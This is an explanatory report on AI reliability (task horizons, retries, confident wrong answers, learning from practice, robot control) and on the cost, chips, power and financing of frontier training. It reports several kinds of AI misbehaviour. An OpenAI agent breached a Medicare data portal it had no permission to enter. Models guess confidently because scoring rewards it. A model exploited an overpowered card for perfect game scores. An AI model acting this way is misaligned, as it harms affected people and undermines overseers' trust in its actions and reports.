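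Some tasks are much harder for a model than others that take people equally long. This could also explain why the risk of failure seems to fall during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. The agent would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, it would succeed on 28% of four-hour tasks, but with this mixture it succeeds on 45%. A researcher who saw only these averages would conclude that the risk falls during a task, although it doesn't fall in any of them. Ord noted this possibility in 2025. Zhao proves that a curve of METR's type is compatible with a constant risk within each task if its slope is 1 or less, as GPT-5's is, and with a rising risk within each task whatever its slope.

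Zhao also tested whether models do the early steps of a long task as accurately as the same steps on their own. In four experiments, two open-weight reasoning models worked through chains of steps that a program could check one at a time. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, the models made more mistakes on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. Giving an agent only the material it needs for the next part of a job may therefore reduce its errors, at least when the job can be split into separate parts.

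Retrying a failed task helps less when an agent fails because the task is unsuitable than when it fails through bad luck. If failure were pure luck, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%, and ten attempts would make success nearly certain. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, a second attempt raises the chance only to 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%.

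Under the same pattern, an agent that has succeeded once at a task has an 83% chance of succeeding at it again, which is higher than its average success rate, because the task probably belongs to the third that always works. After one failure, the chance is 17%. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day can therefore use a short trial to learn which jobs to trust it with, provided that the jobs are alike. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If failures were independent and equally likely on all tasks of the same length, it would be four times shorter by Ord's formula.

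### Confident wrong answers

When a program crashes, its user knows that something is wrong. A false statement in a fluent paragraph gives no such warning.

In October 2026, testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about the logistics of voting in the American midterm elections. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot got the same number of questions, the other four averaged between 7% and 8%. At the overall rate, a voter who asked three questions would have a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong or outdated answer, assuming the errors were independent.

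Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version, which weakens this defence. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections, but measuring the improvement would require repeating the test.

Claude did badly even though Anthropic's best model leads the general capability indices. Voting rules and deadlines change after a model's training text ends, so a correct answer may depend more on whether the product looks up the current rules than on how capable the model is. A figure for "wrong or outdated" answers combines two faults with different remedies. Better search would fix most outdated answers, but preventing invented ones also requires the model to detect when it lacks the information to answer.

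#### Why models guess

A language model asked for the birthday of a little-known chemist may invent one. In pretraining, it was trained on thousands of biographies, and nearly all of them give a date of birth while almost none say "I don't know". If the chemist's birthday appeared only once in the training text, the model may not have retained it, but the most probable continuation is still a date. Margondai and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a language model whose probabilities are statistically accurate must invent some rare facts at a minimum rate. A product built on such a model can still avoid stating invented facts by searching for the answer or declining to give one.

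Later training and testing often make the problem worse. Most benchmarks give one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random is right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores higher than one that declines to answer. Reinforcement learning with the same scoring rule pushes the model towards guessing, and developers who compare models by such scores tend to choose the one that guesses more. Margondai and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues' 2025 argument that these practices reward confident guessing over abstaining.

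Deducting marks for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses c marks and declining scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of one mark and 90% with a penalty of nine. The right penalty depends on the use. Someone brainstorming names for a café can ignore a bad suggestion, while a pharmacist checking a dose may be far better off with no answer than a wrong one.

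A model's stated confidence must also match its accuracy. In a 2024 study that Margondai and colleagues cite, language models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not their answers were correct. For the first frontier models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, stated confidence typically differed from accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. A gap that large would mean, for example, 90% confidence in answers that were correct less than 20% of the time.

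Those models are long out of date, but repeating the measurement on newer ones wouldn't by itself show whether their confidence is a better guide to which answers are right. The leading model scored 53% on that exam in June 2026. If it still reported 90% confidence in every answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 37 points. The gap would have roughly halved because the model answered more questions correctly, even though it still reported the same confidence in its right and wrong answers.

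Error rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, while another answers 60 correctly and 8 wrongly and declines 32. Their error rates are 10% and 8%, but the first model guesses on every question it can't answer correctly, and the second on only a fifth of them. As models learn more, they will give fewer wrong answers to ordinary questions even if they guess as readily as before. The improvement could be much smaller on obscure questions, where users are least able to spot a mistake. The voting test shows that wrong answers are still common on the one subject it covers, but it covers only one month, so it can't show whether they are becoming rarer.

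### Learning from practice

A deployed model can repeat a mistake that a new employee could learn to avoid, because its weights normally stay the same between updates. Anything it learns from one task has to reach the next as text, for example in notes. Developers can retrain the weights on new experience, but Margondai and colleagues point out that models trained on one thing after another tend to lose some of what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

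Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses the board game Earthborne Rangers to test whether models learn from repeated play. Players assemble a deck of cards, then make tactical choices turn by turn. According to Epoch AI, the part of the game used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of attempts. Models play the same part repeatedly, so higher scores in later games are evidence of learning.

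In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence that models learned from experience. Over 30 games, their scores stayed roughly flat and far below those of expert players.

Scores rose sharply with the next generation of models, at first because of an exploit. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by using one overpowered card, according to a summary of the October update on Epoch AI's page *Benjamin Ou*. Epoch AI then banned the card. Finding it took skill, but a model that plays very well from its first game may have learned nothing by its tenth. Still, frontier models' average scores have been above the median human's since GPT-6 Astra's release, and they sometimes match the best players'.

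Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games, and that they improve almost as much as people do. Ten games would take an experienced player between 20 and 40 hours. The July result therefore no longer describes a limit of current AI, less than half a year later.

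It is less certain how far the improvement extends beyond games. A board game has fixed rules and gives a score within hours. At work, an agent may never find out that a client disliked its report, and a policy change may make last month's lesson wrong. Epoch AI's attempt to have Fable 5.1 learn a graphic style from examples went badly, but that involved an earlier model and a standard that nobody had written down. Repeating the attempt with the three models that improved at Earthborne Rangers would be an easy way to find out whether the skill carries over.

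### Controlling robots

Models have much less training data on physical work than on text. Physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, are also harder to undo than digital ones, such as deleting a file that has a backup.

General-purpose language models can control a robot to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate on those tasks could be ten percentage points higher or lower. The simulation also leaves out some causes of failure in real robots, such as worn joints or a box that is heavier than it looks.

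A specialised system did far better on a narrower job. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a setting where the parts and their positions are fairly predictable. At that rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would still fail 40 times. Whether the factory could tolerate this would depend on whether the robot could try again or a person had to stop the line.

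Homes are much less predictable than factories. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Robots have probably improved since researchers collected those data, but the three figures don't measure the improvement, because they come from different robots, tasks and surroundings. The gap between 96% and 12% probably reflects the difference between a production line and a kitchen more than progress during 2026. Measuring a trend would require testing each new system on the same household tasks.

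### Incidents

Reliability figures count every failure equally, but an agent that gives up on a task usually does less damage than one that enters a system it has no permission to use. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable, because a breach that does little harm can still show that an agent was able to enter a system it should not have, and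 the next breach might reach more sensitive data.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October was a different kind of incident. Hackers used one of the company's own AI tools against it and stole about $6.3 billion. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026) that the FBI held North Korea responsible. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of the AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told the Jerusalem Post that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

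If Segal is right, counting the whole $6.3 billion as damage done by AI would be misleading. Thieves who hijack an ordinary administrator's account can also use whatever access it has. But each AI tool a company connects to its systems gives attackers one more thing to hijack, and a more accurate model doesn't remove that risk. Limiting what the tool can reach and requiring a person to approve large transfers would reduce the damage even if the model didn't improve.

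#### Why 19 cases do not give a rate

The published count of 19 cases isn't enough to calculate how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because the rate also depends on how many tasks they carried out in the period covered. The rate would be about one in 500,000 if they carried out ten million tasks, and about one in 50 million if they carried out a billion.

The number of incidents can rise while the risk per use falls. If use grows tenfold in a year while incidents triple, each use becomes less than a third as risky. The public still has a reason to care about the total, because the additional incidents harm people even when the rate is lower. The total also depends on what agents have access to. A useful rate would count only tasks in which the agent could have done comparable harm, since a million recipe suggestions provide almost no evidence about the risk of giving an agent the password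 to a hospital database.

Published lists of cases are also incomplete, because someone has to notice the misbehaviour, report it and decide to disclose it. A company that searches its logs carefully may appear more dangerous than one that never looks, so OpenAI's 19 cases are not evidence that its agents are worse than those of companies that have published none.

Disclosure also takes time, so the fact that most of the cases date from May or June doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the problem over the summer. The Australian government heard of the June breach about three months later. With a similar delay, many cases from August and September would have been missing from a list published in mid-October. To tell whether incidents are becoming rarer, outsiders would need counts by the month each case happened, updated as late reports arrive, and the number of tasks that agents carried out with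 similar access.

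## What it takes to train and run a frontier model

The final training run of a frontier model takes close to 10^27 arithmetic operations. The highest public estimate is 9.4 × 10^26, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures. A final run costs around a billion dollars, and developers spend far more in total because they also pay for experiments, staff and answering users' requests. They have to arrange the chips and electricity years ahead.

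### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model reads text as tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. For each token, every weight in the network takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. During training, working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

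training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 3,000 times as high.

This formula applies to dense models, which use every weight for every token. Sparse models send each token through only part of the network, so only the weights in that part count toward the computation. A sparse model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion per token needs a twentieth of the computation of a dense model of the same size. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation, because the model has to generate attempts before learning from them.

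The same total can also come from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest mainly while they wait for data from memory or from one another.

Outsiders use whichever formula they have numbers for. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI uses a developer's own figure if there is one, and otherwise works from details such as chip-hours. For some models, developers disclose too little for either formula. Epoch AI has searched for such models whose benchmark scores match those of models known to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Scores are a rough guide to computation, because a developer with better methods, or one that distilled a stronger model, can get the same score from a much smaller run.

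About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no estimate, including many of the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic may have trained a larger model than GPT-6 Astra without appearing in the ranking.

### The cost of one run

OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, Axios reported. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which made the chips, gave a similar number in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The speed the chips achieved and the price OpenAI paid are not public. The following example assumes exactly 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second and costing $3 per hour.

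1. Together, the chips perform 10^20 FLOP per second.
2. At that speed, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP takes 9.4 million seconds, or about 109 days.
3. Running 100,000 chips for that long uses about 261 million chip-hours.
4. At $3 each, these cost about $0.8 billion.

The assumed speed may be too high, since it means 40% utilisation for a chip with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases its cost estimates for Chinese models on 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and much less for reinforcement learning, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently. If a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's operations came from reinforcement learning and ran at a quarter of the assumed speed, the run would take 174 days and cost about $1.25 billion. The assumed price could also be too high. Denain and Wu used $1.50 to $3 per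 chip-hour, and the lower figure would halve the cost.

Using more chips makes a run shorter but not cheaper. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online next, according to PC Gamer. If they worked together just as efficiently, they could repeat the run in 27 days for the same $0.8 billion. But larger groups of chips tend to spend more time exchanging data and recovering from faults.

### How fast the runs have grown

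Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Training costs have grown more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, because each dollar buys more computation. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. The three figures roughly agree, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

The record for training compute has grown more slowly recently. Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. GPT-6 Astra, 14 months later, took less than twice as much, whereas growth of fivefold per year would have meant 6.5 times as much. Growth may have slowed, but Grok 4 may also have been unusually large for its time, and some later models without compute estimates may have had larger training runs.

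Developers sometimes do a smaller training run for reasons other than a lack of chips. GPT-5's final run used less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, and Epoch AI thought that market pressure had led OpenAI to release GPT-5 instead of taking the time to scale up post-training. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5, which fits the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

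Growth in training compute comes from more chips, faster chips and longer runs. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If each chip's speed has grown as fast as performance per dollar, the number of chips must have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year to account for the rest of the growth in compute.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of the fivefold growth |
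|---|---|---|
| More chips | about 2.4 | 54% |
| Better chips | about 1.5 | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |

The shares of growth are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

#### Why runs may stop getting longer

A developer that wants a model ready by a certain date can start early and compute for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. Epoch AI's analysis uses yearly gains of 1.35 times for chips and 3 times for training methods, which multiply to 4.05. A run of L years uses chips and methods that are L years old when it ends, so what it achieves is proportional to:

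L × 4.05^(−L)

This is highest when the run length L is 1/ln 4.05 years, or about 8.6 months. If past trends continue, frontier runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit is soft. By the same formula, a six-month or 12-month run achieves only about 6% less than a run of the best length. A developer therefore loses little by finishing sooner, so competition may keep runs well short of nine months. Faster research would also shorten the best length, to 5.7 months if methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range.

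Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, unless developers add chips faster by building larger sites or spreading one run across several. The formula also assumes that a run keeps its original chips and methods to the end. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through with enough engineering work, which would weaken the case for waiting.

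### Experiments, staff and users

Before the final training run, a laboratory tests ideas at small scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with the cost of all the computing that three companies bought for research and development.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
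| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The other figures are estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to the others.

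If a company can learn from the leaders which ideas work, it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax may fit this pattern. Anthropic has said MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to distil it. But Z.ai's share is about as low as OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

The cost of a final run is also a poor guide to how total spending changes. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

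#### Inference

Answering a request takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Inference on a dense model has therefore used as much computation as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would reach that point after processing 60 trillion. With a billion users who each account for 1,000 tokens a day, that would take 60 days. A model used for agents reaches that point sooner, because one job can involve millions of tokens.

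Generating text costs more than the number of operations suggests, because chips have lower utilisation when they generate text than when they train. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

#### What Anthropic pays

Anthropic's listing documents give the clearest recent picture of a leading laboratory's costs. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

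Staff cost much less than computing. Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). These included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Subtracting those charges and the cost of compute leaves about $5.5 billion for salaries, stock awards, marketing and everything else.

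Part of the jump in compute spending reflects higher prices. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The filing doesn't give the actual premium, but if the short-term price was twice as high, the quarter's $10 billion of compute would have cost $7.5 billion under multi-year commitments.

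Long contracts are cheaper but commit Anthropic far into the future. It has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals about 22 years of spending at the third-quarter rate. The contracts secure capacity that rivals may struggle to find if demand grows as Anthropic expects, but Anthropic will owe the money even if demand falls short.

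OpenAI spends a similar amount. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is more than 60 times the cost of the final run in the example above.

### Physical limits

Even a company with enough money may have to wait for chips or a building to put them in. Researchers compare different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

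#### Chips

An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of fast memory, which hold the model's weights and intermediate results. Advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced logic dies and controls nearly all of this packaging.

Epoch AI found that packaging was the first major bottleneck in AI chip production, in late 2024 and early 2025. It also found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of the packaging and fast memory these chips need, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Factories could in principle have moved some logic production from phones and laptops to AI chips, but they had little packaging or memory left to divert, so AI chip output could grow only as fast as manufacturers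 expanded packaging and memory production.

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because more of the chips were a newer, faster type. Across the industry, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

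Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the world's total AI computing power, so the largest runs take up a rising, though still small, share of the world's chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100-equivalents early in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was less than 2% of the world total, which was more than 15 million in January according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If runs stopped getting longer and training compute kept growing fivefold each year, that share would double every year and pass a quarter after four years. A developer would have to take chips away from paying users long before then.

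#### Memory

Fast memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI calculated that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory.

Inference depends on memory even more than training does. A chip has to read the weights from memory again to produce each new token, so faster arithmetic with the same memory may not speed up answers. Better memory can speed them up even if the arithmetic is no faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Improved memory may account for part of the difference, along with better software and faster links between chips.

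#### Electricity

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One gigawatt can supply roughly a million American homes. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. This implies that each year the largest sites get about 1.4 times as much computation per watt as they did the year before.

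Electricity is a small part of the cost. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion to build and equip. Spread over five years, that is $7 billion a year. Running the site at full power for a year at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $0.7 billion, so doubling the electricity price would raise the total by about 9%.

The difficulty is getting enough power to one place soon enough. A company with $35 billion of equipment ready loses far more by leaving it idle than by overpaying for electricity. It can therefore afford generators that would be uneconomic for most other customers, if a supplier can deliver them.

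#### Construction

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for some of the records for computing power at a single site, along with one planned site.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
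| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

If the record for site capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about twelvefold in the 2.1 years that construction takes. A company that starts building a site to match today's record would then open it with about a twelfth of the new record's capacity. Developers therefore have to commit money to buildings before they know what models those buildings will train.

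The planned sites suggest slower growth. Hyperion would be about 2.5 times as large as Colossus 2 was 14 months earlier, whereas the trend would make it four times as large. Companies may have plans that don't yet show up in satellite images or permits, but a site due to open in early 2028 should already be under construction. A single training run can still grow faster than the largest site if developers connect several sites.

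### Cheaper models and a dearer frontier

Matching any past result gets cheaper over time, even as the largest runs get more expensive. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation as the year before, the cost of reaching that level falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. The table applies this rate to the $0.8 billion example and compares it with a frontier run whose cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year.

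| Years after GPT-6 Astra | Cost of matching its training run | Cost of a new frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 1 | $175 million | $2.7 billion |
| 2 | $39 million | $9.6 billion |
| 3 | $9 million | $34 billion |

These are projections, and the middle column is especially uncertain because Epoch AI's interval for the improvement in methods runs from two to six times a year. Matching GPT-6 Astra after two years would cost $88 million at the slowest rate and $10 million at the fastest. The projections cover only the final training run. A company that doesn't know the leaders' unpublished methods would also have to discover them, buy the expertise or distil a stronger model.

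The cost of using a model at a given level of capability has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A task that cost $1 would cost 11 cents a year later at the slow end and about a tenth of a cent at the fast end. Customers already benefit from these falling costs. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price cuts that came with new model versions reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

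Total spending keeps rising because people use the savings to do more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but a firm replaces a chatbot with agents that use 50 times as many tokens, its bill grows fivefold. In training, a method that makes a run three times as efficient could cut its cost by two-thirds, but a laboratory competing for the lead usually spends as much as before, or more, on a stronger model.

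A laboratory with a fixed budget can therefore eventually match today's frontier models and still fall further behind the newest ones. With about $40 million, a twentieth of what GPT-6 Astra's training run cost, it could match that run after about two years if it had access to the same methods. By then, on the same trends, a frontier run would cost about 250 times the laboratory's budget, up from 20 times.

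## Who can build frontier models

At the end of 2025, five American companies were using roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The table compares their chip fleets, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with the chips used to train GPT-6 Astra in the earlier example. That training run used 100,000 chips for 109 days. Each chip was about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the total was about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

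| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share needed for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 21% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 25% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 41% |

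All five had enough chips for such a run, but they also need those chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI used about half of its chips for research and training in 2025, and the run would have taken nearly 30% of that half.

A company that stops buying chips falls behind quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A rival that matched it at the end of 2023 and then bought no more chips would have had about 6% of OpenAI's computing power two years later.

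Chips alone don't put a company in the lead. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although Meta may have had nearly as many chips as Anthropic.

### Owners and renters

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most because it designs its own chips.

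A laboratory can reach the frontier without owning a data centre, but it has to rent from a company with hundreds of thousands of chips to spare, and few companies have that many. These suppliers often compete with the laboratories they rent to. Google rents chips to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models, and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rents some of its computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

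Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Germany, Japan and France have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal roles in AI computing, Epoch AI found.

China's total AI computing power was probably about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI's, and many companies share it. A Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI site. The Horinger site is about as powerful as the site that was the world's largest in September 2024.

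These figures show where the chips are, but not who uses them. A Chinese company can rent a data centre in Thailand, and an American company can serve customers in Brazil from one in Texas.

### How builders pay

Developers pay for computing with revenue, share sales and debt, or rent it from a cloud company that has already bought the chips. Selling shares suits a young company because it owes the buyers no fixed repayments, but the founders give up part of any future profit. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, and Anthropic filed to do so in October.

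China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In the first half of 2026, the two American companies' combined revenue passed a rate of $72 billion a year. If the same ratio held then, the six Chinese firms were earning about $7 billion a year, less than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter alone.

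#### Anthropic's borrowed data centres

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to this programme.

A company created for the purpose borrows about $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, which Fluidstack will rent and run for Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

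The interest rates give a rough idea of what Broadcom's promise is worth. The largest block of protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without protection pays 8.5%. That difference would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's support is worth at most that much, because the unprotected lenders also get repaid last and would charge more for that reason alone.

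Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The evidence is strong for Anthropic, because lenders committed much of this money before its revenue surged, reaching more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. It is weaker for a newcomer, because lenders accepted only 13% of the chip debt without a guarantee. A company without fast-growing revenue or a supplier willing to back it might raise much less money, or pay far more for it.

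The Information hosted a panel on AI financing with executives of three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. In its account of the panel, it described capital, rather than computing power, as the main bottleneck. Either could be the main bottleneck, depending on the company, since those without powerful backers can run out of credit before they run short of computing power.

#### The Bank of England's warning

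The Bank of England is worried about what happens if loans for AI go bad. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one area more likely to spread.

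Anthropic's chip lease illustrates this circularity, because Broadcom guarantees payments for chips that it sells. If demand for AI collapsed and Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose sales just as it had to honour its guarantee, and the chips that secure the debt would probably be worth much less. The guarantee protects lenders well against trouble at Anthropic alone, but less well against an industry-wide slump.

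Borrowing can be easy now even if there is a risk of large losses later. In a slump, laboratories that depend on outside capital would probably have to cut back first, while Google and Meta could keep building with their advertising profits. But Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money to keep expanding at that pace.

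### What export controls change

Chinese developers need more than money, because the United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China. Until recently, Chinese companies could still rent these chips abroad. TechSpot explained that American rules allowed non-Chinese data centres in permitted countries to buy advanced Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese customers. An earlier rule would have closed this gap, but the Trump administration withdrew it before it fully took effect.

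A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule's effect will depend partly on how many licences the government grants.

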